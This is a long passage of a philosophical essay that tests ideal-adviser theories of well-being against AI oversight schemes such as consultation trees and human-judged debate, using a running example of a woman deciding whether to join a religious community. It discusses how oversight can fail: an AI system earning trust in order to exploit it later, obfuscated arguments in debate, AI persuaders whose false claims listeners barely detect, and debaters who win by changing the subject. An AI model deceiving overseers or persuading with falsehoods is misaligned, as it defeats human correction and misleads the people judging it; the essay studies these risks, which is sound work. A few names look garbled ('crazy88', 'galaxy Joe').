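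The adviser could instead live the lives one after another and remember them all, but her memories would change the later lives. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, gives the example of John F. Kennedy's assassination. If every life included 1963, the news would shock her only the first time. A slow discovery of religious faith would be just as hard to repeat. The order would matter too, since ten lives can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders and each might give her different preferences.

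Amnesia is meant to solve this. Before each life begins, the adviser forgets everything, so she experiences that life as its owner would. At the end she gets all the memories back. Sobel thought this the most plausible way to inform her, but he worried that suddenly recalling a life from a very different evaluative perspective may be quite unlike living it. An adult may remember being terrified of the dark and find it funny. An adviser who recalled a morning in the chapel alongside a thousand other lives might likewise remember everything that happened but no longer feel why it mattered.

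Sobel also suggested that the process might drive her insane. A defender could stipulate that the adviser stays sane, but crazy88 and the co-author point out that anyone similar enough to Mara to set the standard for her good might go mad. The stipulation would then leave no suitable adviser.

Even a successful procedure would produce too many informed selves. People's perspectives change over time, so there is a different informed self for each moment of a person's life. Campbell asks whether we should idealize Susan at age 5, at 20 or at her present age of 50. If the end of life is the best vantage point, there is an informed self for the end of every life she might still lead. Picking one of these selves looks arbitrary, and combining them requires some way of trading off their preferences. A theorist who hopes that they would all agree needs to argue for that.

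### An adviser with no character of her own

Rosati's second argument concerns the adviser's personality. Norlin explains it by contrasting the choice of a life with the choice of an ice cream flavor. Choosing licorice over peach doesn't change a person's tastes, but someone deciding whether to be attentive to other people's feelings or stubbornly blind to them is choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. Normally, a person has to be sympathetic already to fully appreciate the sympathetic life, and insensitive to fully appreciate the insensitive one. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to adapt so completely to each life that she had no independent personality from which to prefer either.

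Shemmer gives a shorter version of the objection that covers both Sobel's and Rosati's arguments. To decide which way of experiencing an event is best, the adviser would have to occupy conflicting points of view at once, but experiencing the event from one rules out experiencing it from another. He thinks the objection succeeds against the usual form of the theory, but not against the one version of Railton's view that he considers coherent.

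According to the objection, full information could alter the adviser's capacity to value things as well as overload her mind. In a passage that Murphy quotes, Sobel held that the limitations removed by full information "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Mara is probably attached to her father partly because she has only one father and a limited number of years with him. An adviser who remembered growing up in thousands of different circumstances might understand this attachment perfectly without sharing it, and would then lack one of the concerns that Mara needs her to weigh.

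Norlin doubts that Rosati shows such an adviser to be impossible, since in the end Rosati can only insist that trying to imagine one leads to vexing problems. People can do a little of what Rosati describes. A novelist, for example, can write convincingly as a saint in one chapter and as a bully in the next. But the novelist can return to her own character to decide which of them she would rather be, whereas the adviser is supposed to decide without favoring any of the characters she has been.

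### Comparing two lives at a time

Campbell replies by asking the adviser an easier question. His adviser enters each of a person's possible lives, forgets everything else during it, and vividly recalls it afterwards. She then compares the lives two at a time and says which was more satisfying, meaning which felt better on the whole. She can repeat any life as often as she likes. A life gets two points for each comparison it wins, one for each that is too close to call, and none for each loss.

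Suppose she can't tell whether X was more satisfying than Y, or Y than Z, but she is sure that X was more satisfying than Z. Then X scores 3, Y scores 2 and Z scores 1, so rough comparisons have produced a definite ranking. The ranking is also trustworthy if every life has some real level of satisfaction and she can detect any difference above a fixed size. If X is in fact more satisfying than Y, then X beats every life that Y beats, and any life that beats X also beats Y, so X can't score lower than Y.

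This means the adviser doesn't need a special character. Campbell expects any adviser who had the same experiences to give the same ranking, because the satisfaction is already part of each experience. If they all agree, having many voices isn't a problem. He suggests that even a lab rat might be able to rank the experiences by pressing levers.

Campbell concedes that nobody could fully appreciate a sadist's delight in causing suffering and a philanthropist's delight in relieving it at the same time. But he replies that nobody can fully appreciate chocolate and strawberry ice cream at the same time either, and people still compare them. This is a good answer to Shemmer's version of the argument, which requires the adviser to occupy both points of view at once. It works less well against Sobel's worry about recollection, because Campbell has to assume an idealized memory that preserves how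 each moment felt, however the adviser has changed since.

Campbell accepts a larger limitation, which is that his adviser ranks lives by how they feel from the inside. Campbell allows that the most satisfying life open to someone might be a serial killer's, though the adviser needn't want that life for anyone. If Mara wanted to know only which future would feel better, his method would show what a good answer looks like. But she also wants to know whether she would be wasting her training or abandoning her father, and a ranking by feeling might not tell her, because she could feel wonderful while doing both.

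*Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, a paper on people whose preferences depend on the life they lead, suggests another way to avoid the single standpoint. It argues that a life's value for someone depends on how she feels about it while leading it, and that her preference between two lives does not settle which is better. On this view, the professional's opinion of the convent is irrelevant, as is the nun's opinion of the office. But someone still has to decide whether the nun favors her life more strongly than the professional favors hers, and the two women may not measure their lives on the same scale.

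### How much experience a comparison needs

Anton Tupa rejects Sobel's first claim in his 2006 dissertation, *Development and Defense of a Desire-Satisfaction Conception of Well-Being*. He doubts that knowing what something is like is evaluative in any important sense, and argues that an adviser could assess a life accurately from facts about it without adopting its point of view. We can clearly make some comparisons this way. For example, nobody needs to live through a day of reading a good novel and a day of being attacked by baboons to know that the first is better.

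Sobel didn't have to deny this, because his claim is only about some lives. Cases are harder when the facts include a change in what the person cares about. L. A. Paul made these cases famous in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what it is like in a way nothing else could, and personally transformative if it changes her core preferences. Her main example is an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted all say it is marvelous, but that a human can't understand why.

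Paul's two kinds of transformation correspond closely to Sobel's two claims, although she wrote about ordinary people's choices and he wrote about ideal advisers. She argued that people facing a transformative choice can't assign a value to the outcome by imagining it, so they can't choose rationally in the usual way. They might instead choose based on whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become.

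Several philosophers think this objection rules out comparison too quickly. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa argued in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) that people can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. If most members with temperaments like Mara's say they are glad they joined, that is evidence about how she would feel. Such estimates may solve the epistemic half of the problem, but she can't use them to decide how much her future self's opinion should count, because joining would also change the standard by which she judges.

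Richard Pettigrew addresses this second half in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He proposes that a person choose by a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value, and he leaves people considerable freedom over the weights. Mara could then decide without any self who appreciates everything, but her present self would have to choose the weights.

Another reply is that Sobel's argument demands too much by requiring an adviser who never errs. An amnesiac adviser with slightly distorted recollections could still be right about most pairs of lives. If slight distortion disqualified her, it would also disqualify anyone who compares two vacations from memory. She also doesn't need an answer for every pair. If Mara's informed selves kept disagreeing about two lives, perhaps neither life is better, just as some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald.

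This reply works well if the adviser's preference is only evidence of which life is better. It is harder to accept if her preference is supposed to make a life good, because then there is nothing for her recollections to be slightly wrong about. Mara can already rule out a life with the baboons. She most needs help with close comparisons between very different lives, and the reply helps least there because a slightly distorted memory could change the result.

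### A tree in which nobody has lived either life

None of these philosophers had consultation trees in mind, so the rest of the comparison applies their arguments to a new case. A tree seems at first to avoid the objection completely, because nobody has to remember a thousand lives and stay sane. One copy of Mara can study the community and another can study her profession, and the root compares what they send her.

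But her copies send her reports, which are the option Sobel rejected first. These reports are also less informative than the ones he considered, because the copies haven't lived the lives they describe. A copy with a day to work reads what other people wrote and summarizes it. By the earlier estimate, the root can spend about 24 minutes on each answer. Twenty years in the community would include about 117,000 waking hours, or about 292,000 times as much.

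The tree doesn't contain many standpoints, either, because the copies all share Mara's present concerns. This protected them from Rosati's objection that the adviser is a different agent, but here it is a weakness. More copies can collect more facts about religious life and still all see those facts as outsiders.

The copies could look for people who have lived both lives, such as former members who went back to their professions. Their testimony would be very valuable, but it has the problem of lives in series. They returned to work after years in a community, so they can't say what an uninterrupted career would have been like. Those who stayed may also have found something in the community that those who left didn't.

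### The step that nobody can divide

However finely a tree divides a question, each copy has to draw a conclusion from the answers she receives. If she delegated that step, the next copy would have the same task, so at some point someone has to reach a conclusion herself. Debate also ends with a judge who considers the last disputed statement and decides. Both procedures therefore end with a step that takes place entirely in one person's head.

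Someone who multiplies 12 by 17 may split the problem into 10 × 17 and 2 × 17, but 170 and 34 just come to her, and she can't say how. This is usually harmless, because almost everyone gets such small steps right and anybody can check them. It becomes a problem when the final step contains most of the difficulty.

Suppose the root asks her copies to rate Mara's two options from 0 to 10 in three respects, and they all agree on the ratings.

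| | Stay in the job | Join the community |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 8 | 2 |
| Family | 7 | 3 |
| Prayer | 2 | 9 |

Mara's present concerns might give achievement 50% of the weight, family 30% and prayer 20%. The job would then score 6.5 and the community 3.7. After some years in the community, she might give achievement 10%, family 20% and prayer 70%, and the community would score 7.1 and the job 3.6. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the copies could divide up the question and answer every part correctly without settling which weights to use. The root could ask another copy to choose the weights, but that copy would be in exactly the same position as the root.

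Some of the abilities used in a final judgment take years to develop. An experienced chess player can see that a position is promising before she can explain why, because she has seen thousands like it. A popular and probably exaggerated estimate is that mastering a field takes 10,000 hours, or 1,250 eight-hour days, and each copy has only one such day. The tree as a whole has enough hours, but dividing them among copies would not produce this kind of ability, just as having a billion people each practice the piano for a day would not produce a pianist.

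Much of what makes a life attractive to those who live it may depend on abilities like these. Someone who has prayed for ten years may notice differences between one hour of prayer and another that a beginner can't detect, as a musician hears things in a quartet that other people miss. A copy could write down that such differences exist, but she couldn't teach the root to notice them by the end of the day.

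A strong tree can keep notes in a shared memory and consult the same copies again, which helps with knowledge that people can write down. It also allows more rounds of questions, which helps because people often find the right question only after seeing the answers to several wrong ones. But the notes can't hold an ability that nobody has put into words. Choosing an expert for the root would supply that ability from the start, which would be sensible for a question about bridges. For Mara's question, though, the expert would be a contemplative nun, so the verdict would no longer come from Mara's standpoint.

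### A parliament of possible selves

If the copies in a tree are too alike, they could be allowed to grow apart. The closest precedent is the parliament that crazy88 and a co-author discuss, which adapts an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Some versions of Mara would develop in the community and others in her profession, starting from various times in her life, and a selection of them would vote on her choice and make trades. Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* lists voting, negotiation and betting between representatives of different perspectives as possible kinds of idealization.

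Crazy88 and the co-author argue that the parliament avoids three of Sobel's four objections. Having too many voices is not a problem, they say, because voting and trading combine them. Distorted recollection and insanity are not concerns either, because nobody lives more than one life or has amnesia. They are unsure whether the parliament avoids the fourth objection, that an adviser used to a far better existence might think the actual person better off dead.

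This seems right about recollection and insanity. The answer to too many voices is less complete, because Sobel's difficulty was how to trade off the views of informed selves who disagree, and "let them vote" leaves the voting rule unspecified. Crazy88 and the co-author partly accept this. They think the parliament may be inadequate as a definition of what is good for someone but plausible as a way of finding out. They say they would consider themselves better informed about their own values if they knew how it had voted.

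They concede that members may overrate or underrate parts of their own lives, since no member can compare her life with all the others. Whether this ruins the method depends on whether the members' combined knowledge is good enough in practice. Choosing members at random could also produce "a vote by the mad" if most of a person's possible lives would drive her insane.

Choosing sane members wouldn't settle how many seats each possible life should get. Suppose Mara has a 70% chance of staying in her job if nobody advises her. If the seats reflect how likely each future is, seven members out of ten will have spent their lives in that profession. They may well vote for the life they know, and the parliament would then mostly recommend what Mara was already likely to do. Giving each life an equal number of seats would avoid this, but someone would have to decide which lives count as different.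 A parliament with one member each from law, banking, medicine and the convent has a secular majority, while one with a member from each of four religious orders and one from an office has a religious majority.

Accurate simulations also raise a moral concern. Crazy88 and the co-author worry that such simulations might be moral agents, to whom their creators would have responsibilities. A version of Mara who had spent twenty simulated years in the community would have friends there and a life she might not want to end when the vote was over. The short-lived copies in a basic tree raise a similar concern, but they have much less time to form friendships or build a life they would want to continue.

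### When the votes go round in a circle

Suppose Mara can join the community (A), stay in her job (B), or work part-time and live near the community as a lay associate (C). Three versions of her, who have lived different lives, rank the options as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, who values commitment | A | B | C |
| Clare, who values her career | B | C | A |
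| Ines, who values balance | C | A | B |

Each ranking makes sense. Ruth would rather commit fully to one thing than partly to two. Clare would accept part-time work to avoid giving up her profession. Ines wants both lives but would choose prayer if she could have only one.

A majority prefers A to B (Ruth and Ines), a majority prefers B to C (Ruth and Clare), and a majority prefers C to A (Clare and Ines), so the majority preferences form a cycle. Whichever option the three adopt, two of them would prefer the same alternative. Trading doesn't help when this is the only decision, because if any two agree on an option, the third can win one of them over by offering an option they both like better.

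They could vote on two options and then put the winner against the one left over. If they start with A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If they start with B and C, the final winner is A, and if they start with C and A, it is B. The option held back always wins, so whoever sets the order decides Mara's future. In a consultation tree, the root would set the order by choosing when to ask each question, and she might not realize that it mattered.

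Scoring doesn't break the circle either, because the options tie. If a first choice gets two points and a second choice gets one, every option gets three points. Campbell's method gives each option two points, for one win and one defeat. His scores worked for satisfaction because he assumed that the comparisons all reflected a single scale, and three people with different values may not share one.

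The members could also report how strongly they feel, from 0 to 100.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Clare | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Ines | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 120 | 150 | 190 |

C now wins, assuming that Ruth's 100 means the same as Clare's. But if Ruth's vocation matters to her three times as much as anything matters to the other two, her ratings should count triple. The totals then become 320 for A, 250 for B and 190 for C, which moves A from last place to first. Crazy88 and the co-author note that this is the old problem of comparing different people's well-being, arising within a single person. To weight the ratings, somebody has to judge how much each life's concerns matter, and none of Ruth, Clare and Ines is a neutral judge of that.

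A lottery would end the argument, but it would treat the three options as equally good, which none of the members believes. Any rule that breaks the circle depends on a judgment that isn't in the members' rankings. Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result in 1951. With three or more options, no rule that works from rankings alone can always produce a consistent group ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and compare each pair of options only by how members rank that pair, unless it copies one member's ranking.

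Circles like this needn't be common. If three voters rank three options at random, a circle appears one time in eighteen. Copies in a basic tree would produce fewer still, because they share Mara's present concerns and would usually agree. But that agreement is not very reassuring, because it comes largely from including only Mara's present standpoint and leaving out Ruth's and Ines's.

### The judge's last comparison

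In debate, Mara is the judge, so it is clear that her standpoint settles the matter. Debate also avoids some of the tree's difficulties. The debaters may have read every published memoir of religious life, and they choose how to divide up the question, so Mara doesn't have to find the right questions herself. Following an argument usually takes less skill than inventing one. A debate about an advanced theorem might depend on whether x² + x + 1 equals (x + ½)² + ¾, which she could check with school algebra without knowing what the theorem means.

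The final step in Mara's own debate is unlikely to be so easy. Suppose Alice says that Mara would be more contented in the community, Bob says that by her present standards she would have wasted her training, and each accepts the other's claim. Neither has made a false statement for the other to expose. They disagree only about which consideration matters more, and Mara has to decide this even though she has never lived in a religious community and has seen only the first part of a career.

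Mara knows from experience how it feels to finish a difficult project, but she has only Alice's word for what it is like to sing the psalms at dawn. If people tend to give more weight to what they can vividly imagine, she may favor the job for a reason unrelated to its merits. Alice can point this out, and Mara can try to correct for it, but she doesn't know by how much. She can't learn this from the experiments on debate, because they measured judges' accuracy on questions with known answers.

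She could reduce the imbalance by spending a month as a guest of the community before hearing the debate. That would give her some of the experience Sobel thought necessary, and she would probably still be recognizably herself afterward. She would get to know the timetable, the food and the company, but not what ten years of prayer are like. If she began to learn that, she would no longer be judging from quite the same standpoint as when she arrived.

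## The objection that the advice cannot be understood or used

Even if a fully informed adviser could exist, could compare every life open to Mara, and shared her concerns, the adviser would still have to tell Mara something she could use. If Mara asked why she should join the community, the adviser might have to reply, "I remember both lives and prefer the one with the prayer, but nothing you could read or hear would show you why." Shemmer argues that a coherent ideal adviser theory has to exclude advice like this, and that it then gives the wrong answer about what is good for some people.

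### Adjusting one's own wishes for someone else

Shemmer imagines an informed self who has tasted many good wines and now wants expensive ones. The actual person has a less trained palate and wouldn't get enough pleasure from them to justify the price. The adviser therefore has to adjust her wishes to suit him, and the theory includes no method for doing this. She might want him to have everything she wants for herself except the things he wouldn't enjoy. But this rule depends on the notion of enjoyment, and Shemmer thinks the theory is supposed to explain pleasure and well-being. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent is circular for the same reason.

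The theory can't accept whatever the adviser wants for him, either. If she wanted leisure for herself and hard work for him, we would think she perversely wished to see him suffer, and we wouldn't conclude that hard work was good for him. But any standard that excludes her wish is an addition to the theory, and Shemmer points out that it takes away some of the theory's original appeal. The idea was to find out what someone like him would want with better information, without assuming any separate standard for his desires.

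Shemmer therefore looks for standards that don't mention well-being. The adviser's wishes have to be reasonable and yield a definite answer. Shemmer also proposes a "minimal autonomy constraint", which rules out advice that the actual person "could not even in principle reasonably accept". The person doesn't have to understand the justification himself, as long as there could be someone he reasonably trusts who does. If there couldn't be, Shemmer considers the advice an imposition.

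Suppose a man is about to drink bitter lemonade, which he dislikes, because he thinks it is gin. If his informed self simply wanted him to stop wanting the drink, she would be wishing for an inexplicable break in his psychology. If she imagined that he already knew everything she knows, she would in effect be advising herself, which the advice model was meant to avoid. Shemmer concludes that she has to imagine him learning what she wants for him and ask whether it would then be rational for him to go along with it.

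Some advice passes this test easily. A man who mistakes petrol for gin could in principle check what is in the glass, and he would rather not die. But suppose he has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and his adviser, a fully informed version of himself, has tried vanilla and prefers it. Shemmer thinks the adviser can't justify vanilla to him, because this preference doesn't help him get anything he already wants. The adviser might instead claim that a mango would give him exactly the delight he gets from his favorite ice cream. He wants that delight, but nobody he trusts could verify that the two experiences feel the same. The adviser's tastes may also keep changing, because each new moment of life brings new information, and advice that depended on them would change too. The advice that remains combines the person's own goals, or those he has good reason to adopt, with information that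 other people could check.

Shemmer's last step is to show that this leaves out too much. He imagines wanting to see the latest Bond film and then having a terrible time at it. The film was fine for an action film, but watching it made him want something subtler, and he would have loved a drama. Most people would say the drama would have been better for him. Yet no information available beforehand would have given him a reason to change his mind, so his informed self couldn't reasonably have wanted him to choose the drama. In a more serious example, a man despises gay people, and his informed self has come to respect them after two weeks on an island with a gay man. Readers will think the man's life would improve if he changed too, but he could only conclude that his informed self had lost his mind.

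The constraint is probably less severe for a bounded overseer than for the theory. If 19 of 20 people with Shemmer's tastes left the Bond film wishing they had seen a drama, a friend could sensibly tell him so. The theory can't use this evidence without assuming that he wants to enjoy himself, and enjoyment is one of the things it has to explain. An overseer who isn't trying to define anyone's good can simply assume that he wants to enjoy himself. The man on the mainland is a harder case, because copies of him would share his contempt, and he would find their advice easy to accept.

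### An adviser who finds Mara's life not worth living

Sobel's 1994 article describes even less usable advice. An adviser who had experienced a nearly perfect existence might decide that the actual person was so limited that she would be better off dead. Crazy88 and a co-author compare this to how we might see our own lives after an accident left us with severe brain damage. Our lives might still be fairly good, but we might not see that because they would be so much worse than before.

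Sobel worries that the adviser would judge Mara's life by how far it falls short of her own. He isn't claiming that an adviser should never recommend death, since death may sometimes be best for a person. An obvious reply is to give the adviser accurate knowledge of how Mara's life feels to Mara, including how much pleasure she gets from small improvements. This works only if the adviser can set her own experience aside, and Sobel doubts that she could.

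The autonomy constraint would block the advice in any case, because Mara couldn't check a comparison with a life better than any human being has lived. Bounded overseers are even safer, because the copies in a consultation tree have had no better life than Mara's, and a debate judge has had only her own. A debater could still produce a mild version of the effect by describing a life so good that Mara's seemed poor by comparison, but Mara would at least know that she had felt content that morning.

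### Who has to see the justification

Shemmer was writing about a single informed self, so applying his constraint to trees and debates goes beyond what he argued. Suppose the root of a tree tells Mara to join. Mara asks why, and the root shows her the ten answers behind the verdict and explains how they led to it. If Mara doubts one of the answers, the root of a strong tree can put a follow-up question to the copy who wrote it, and that copy can question the copies below her. In a basic tree, the copy who wrote the answer has already finished, so the root has to ask a new copy, who may defend the answer on quite different grounds from those that produced it.

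Mara could question any answer in a ten-level tree, and she could follow any one chain of answers to the bottom, since it would involve only ten copies. But reading all 1,111,111,111 answers at one minute each would take her more than 6,000 years of eight-hour days, so she couldn't question them all.

Whether this satisfies the constraint depends on how we read the constraint. Let s be a step in the justification and p a person Mara reasonably trusts.

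- Step by step: for every s, there is some p who sees why s holds.
- As a whole: there is some p who, for every s, sees why s holds.

A tree can meet the step-by-step requirement if Mara trusts her copies, because a copy worked on each answer. It doesn't meet the requirement that one person grasp the whole. Shemmer's phrase "someone that the AS [actual self] reasonably trusts" seems to mean a single person, though he asks only that this person *could* see the justification. Someone with unlimited time and memory could take in the whole tree, but she would be very like an ideal adviser, and Mara would have the old reasons to wonder whether to trust her.

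Requiring one person with ordinary abilities to grasp everything would exclude too much. Mathematicians rely on the classification of finite simple groups, a catalog of the basic building blocks of symmetry, whose original proof runs to thousands of pages by about a hundred authors. Probably nobody has checked every line. But some experts know how the parts fit together, and the step-by-step requirement doesn't guarantee that anyone understands even that much about the advice. For example, two copies could each justify what they reported about the community's finances while no one saw that Mara might lose her savings.

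An intermediate requirement seems most sensible. Someone Mara trusts should see why the main parts, if true, support the advice, and someone she trusts should have checked each part. The root can outline how the parts support the advice, since she knows the original question and has read the ten answers. Her outline is only as good as the match between the questions she asked and the ones the copies below her answered.

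Debate does worse by this standard. Only the debaters have seen the justification for the claims they leave uncontested, and Mara has no independent reason to trust either of them. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a more ambitious hope for human-moderated debate, that any answer people rely on will ultimately rest on something a person fully understood, but a judge may fully understand the last step of a debate without understanding the answer.

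Shemmer's constraint concerns what someone could see, which favors debate, because Alice would have had to defend a different claim to Mara if Bob had contested it. Shemmer also allows the man with the petrol to set up a mechanism to verify the evidence and then act on the result. Debate might be such a mechanism. It gives Mara a reason to believe that a justification exists, much as a patient has a reason to accept an operation when a rival surgeon has looked for objections and found none. Mara loses that reason when an argument is obfuscated, because the honest debater then knows that something is wrong but can't say where.

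### Reasoning that no copy could follow

All of this assumes that somebody can see the justification. Christiano raised a doubt about this when he first described considered judgment. A four-year-old who could consult her own considered judgment about political economy would still have nothing sensible to say about it. She would also play terrible chess. An adult with the same help could probably play perfectly, because an adult knows to ask questions such as "How should I approach this?" and has a few days to work through the answers.

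Christiano hoped that adults are past a threshold beyond which more time and more copies would let them reach any conclusion that good reasoning could reach. If there is no such threshold, the child's failure suggests that adults would also fail on harder questions. They would have difficulty telling, just as the child wouldn't notice that anything was missing from her answers.

His later post *Towards formalizing universality* asks whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some kinds of reasoning work but are impossible for people to understand. It defines an overseer as "ascription universal" if the overseer is better informed than any particular simpler computation. The overseer is then said to "epistemically dominate" each of those computations. Roughly, this means that once we know what the overseer thinks, finding out what the computation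 "believes" wouldn't change our minds. For any statement X,

Pr(X | a, c) = Pr(X | a),

where a is the overseer's probability for X and c is any probability that we could reasonably read into the computation's workings.

Suppose an AI system recommends that Mara join, and part of its calculations amounts to a prediction that the community will close within five years. An overseer who dominates the system would know about the prediction even if the system never mentioned it. She would also know if the system were planning to deceive her, so we shouldn't expect the plan to work.

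Alex Zhu tests the idea on a famous mathematician in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* Srinivasa Ramanujan produced nearly 3,900 results, many of them through flashes of insight that he couldn't explain. In one story, a friend read him a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. This is equivalent to

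x² = n(n + 1)/2,

and the answer is n = 288 and x = 204. Ramanujan replied at once with a continued fraction, a fraction nested inside other fractions, that solved the puzzle for streets of any length. He said that he knew the answer had to be a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and it came to his mind.

One fraction that works is 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)). Stopping after eight terms gives 577/408, where 577 = 2 × 288 + 1 and 408 = 2 × 204. Stopping after any other even number of terms gives another solution.

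A tree could solve the original puzzle without insight. The root could have 451 copies each try one value of n, and anyone can check that 204² and 288 × 289/2 are both 41,616. Zhu accepts that explicit reasoning is good at verifying results like Ramanujan's, since mathematicians have now proved nearly all of them. He doubts that such reasoning could reproduce the intuitions that led to them, because as far as he knows no mathematician since has reasoned as Ramanujan did.

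An overseer would need more than verification. Ramanujan's intuitions might also support claims that nobody can check, and an overseer who dominated him would have to know what to make of those. She could rely on his record, because people may reasonably trust an intuition that keeps turning out to be right. But she can't tell from the record whether a source is always right or right only when people can check, since both kinds would produce the same 3,900 successes. If she started out thinking the first twice as likely as the second, she should still think so afterwards, which leaves a one in three chance that the source is unreliable just where she depends on it. That suspicion is strange when applied to Ramanujan, but reasonable for an AI system that might be earning trust in order to exploit it later.

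To do better, the overseer has to know how the reasoning works. A commenter on Zhu's post guessed that the tree would have to reverse-engineer an AI theorem-prover of this kind and then reason the same way. This could require new theory, and the commenter thought the amount of computation needed might grow faster than any fixed power of the amount originally used.

Even if the tree had the resources to do this, doing it might defeat the purpose. Copies can imitate any computer by following written instructions, so they could run the theorem-prover by hand, or even galaxy Joe. Each copy would update a few numbers and could check that she had done so correctly, but none would know what the numbers meant or why they supported the conclusion. Nobody in the tree could therefore explain the advice to Mara, even though the tree as a whole would contain the information behind it.

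Another commenter suggested a more cautious rule for one use of the tree, under which a computation is treated as suspect unless the copies can understand it within some fixed multiple of its length. This rule would keep the advice intelligible, but the tree would also reject some good advice, as Shemmer's adviser had to do with the drama.

### Insight and persuasion

A person can understand a justification and still not know whether to accept it. Carlsmith's novel, which turns altruists into egoists without telling them anything false, is easy to read. Suppose an altruist uses Shemmer's constraint to decide whether to read it. The people who can see the case for egoism may all be egoists because they have read the book. The advice to become an egoist then meets the constraint if, and only if, she reasonably trusts them. Mara has the same problem with the nuns, who understand the life of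 prayer best but have every reason to think well of it.

The taste test that Sobel used to defend informed desires suggests a way to tell insight from persuasion. People cleanse their palates, arrive equally hungry and try the flavors in varying order, preferably without the experimenter knowing which is which, so that they learn what each flavor is really like. Mara could test a debate the same way by reading the description of the chapel in plain prose, hearing the two sides in the opposite order, and returning to the question on a different day. If her attraction to the community depended on the wording or the order, it was probably weak evidence about the community.

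This test would catch a good deal of mere persuasion, but it works less well for the novel. The book might affect its readers in any order and on any day, and it changes how much they care about other people, not their picture of what egoism is like. Carlsmith has another example that is difficult for Sobel's criterion. People regularly come to regard time in a bliss-inducing machine as the highest good after trying it, because it gives their brains such a strong reward. They know exactly what the machine is like, but someone who cares about other things could still reasonably consider the change an addiction.

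### Persuasive AI and its listeners

Researchers can measure how easily AI systems can change people's minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, listeners rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with one persuader, and rated it again. These conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the listeners whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, elite competitive debaters, and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

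In the first two experiments, AI moved opinions 13.9 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. The debaters did worse, even after practicing against the AI and seeing what it would have said at important moments.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Effect compared with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 294 | under 1 | – |
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 points lower |
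| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 points lower |
| AI limited to human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 points lower |

The limited AI did no better than the coached debaters, so the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of *accurate* claims for only 75%. Listeners could also barely tell when a persuader was unreliable. The share of claims that were false correlated at just 0.05 with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

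In the fourth experiment, listeners could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on a new donation was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Because most of these effects faded, the results give some support to the idea that Mara should wait a while before acting on a verdict.

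These experiments did not test debate, because every listener heard from one persuader and nobody replied. They also used policy positions with no agreed right answer, so they can't show whether the listeners ended up with better opinions. But they do show that debate depends heavily on the opponent. If Mara can't recognize false claims herself, Bob has to find them among dozens of others that she will otherwise accept.

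The evidence on judges who hear both sides is more encouraging. In experiments by Khan and colleagues, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports a similar benefit from training. An opponent may also reduce the advantage of fluency. In *This House Debates AI*, an older model, Llama 3.1 405B, faced 20 experienced human debaters in 100 formal debates, and raters who read both sides judged it the winner 51.2% of the time. The comparison with the results of Hackenburg and colleagues is rough, because they used newer models and the raters here judged who debated better rather than who was right.

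Limits on length also look useful, since they removed much of the AI's persuasive advantage. But listeners said they learned less from the limited AI, so Mara might lose information along with the persuasion.

The results also matter for trees, at least when trained systems replace the copies. At 240 words a minute, the root could read about 5,800 words in the 24 minutes she has for each answer. The AI in these experiments needed only about 1,800 words for a typical conversation. Answers as long as the root could read would leave plenty of room for a persuasive falsehood, including one that makes each reader repeat it. Matching the limited AI would mean cutting each answer to about 330 words, which is very little for a report on several memoirs.

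### A good answer to some other question

Advice can also be true, clear and important without helping to answer the question. Joe Collman argues in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question* that well-meaning judges would encourage this. The judges that Irving and colleagues describe are supposed to reward useful truths. Suppose Mara has asked about the community, but Bob instead tells her that two of her father's medicines are dangerous together and that she should phone him tonight. If this is true, it is more useful to her than anything Alice can say about religious life.

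Collman's argument is about judges who choose whatever they think will have the best consequences. When enough is at stake, such a judge will give the verdict she thinks is best for the world, even if her instructions call for a different one. With perfect debaters, enough is always at stake, because they could always reveal some extremely valuable piece of information. That information is unlikely to have much to do with the question, so both debaters would do best to ignore the question and compete to reveal the most valuable thing they know. Collman is more than 99% confident that this is a problem for perfect play with such judges, but much less sure how much it matters in practice.

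One might object that Mara has heard the warning whoever wins, so she can phone her father and still give the win to Alice. Collman replies that her verdict also trains the systems. Rewarding Bob will make them more likely to volunteer urgent information in the future, and she may think this matters more than getting an answer today.

A sensible judge might still refuse to reward Bob for changing the subject, because she can foresee that systems trained this way would stop answering questions. But the debaters would try to talk her out of refusing, and people aren't consistent enough to resist every such attempt. Rewarding Bob also has a drawback even if it is the right decision, because once well-behaved systems sometimes change the subject for good reasons, people can no longer treat a change of subject as a sign that something has gone wrong.

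If training is over and Mara's verdict won't affect any future debate, she has no reason to reward Bob for the warning, though he may still warn her out of habit. His advice would easily meet Shemmer's constraint, because Mara can ask a pharmacist about the medicines and doesn't want her father to die, but she still wouldn't know whether to join the community.

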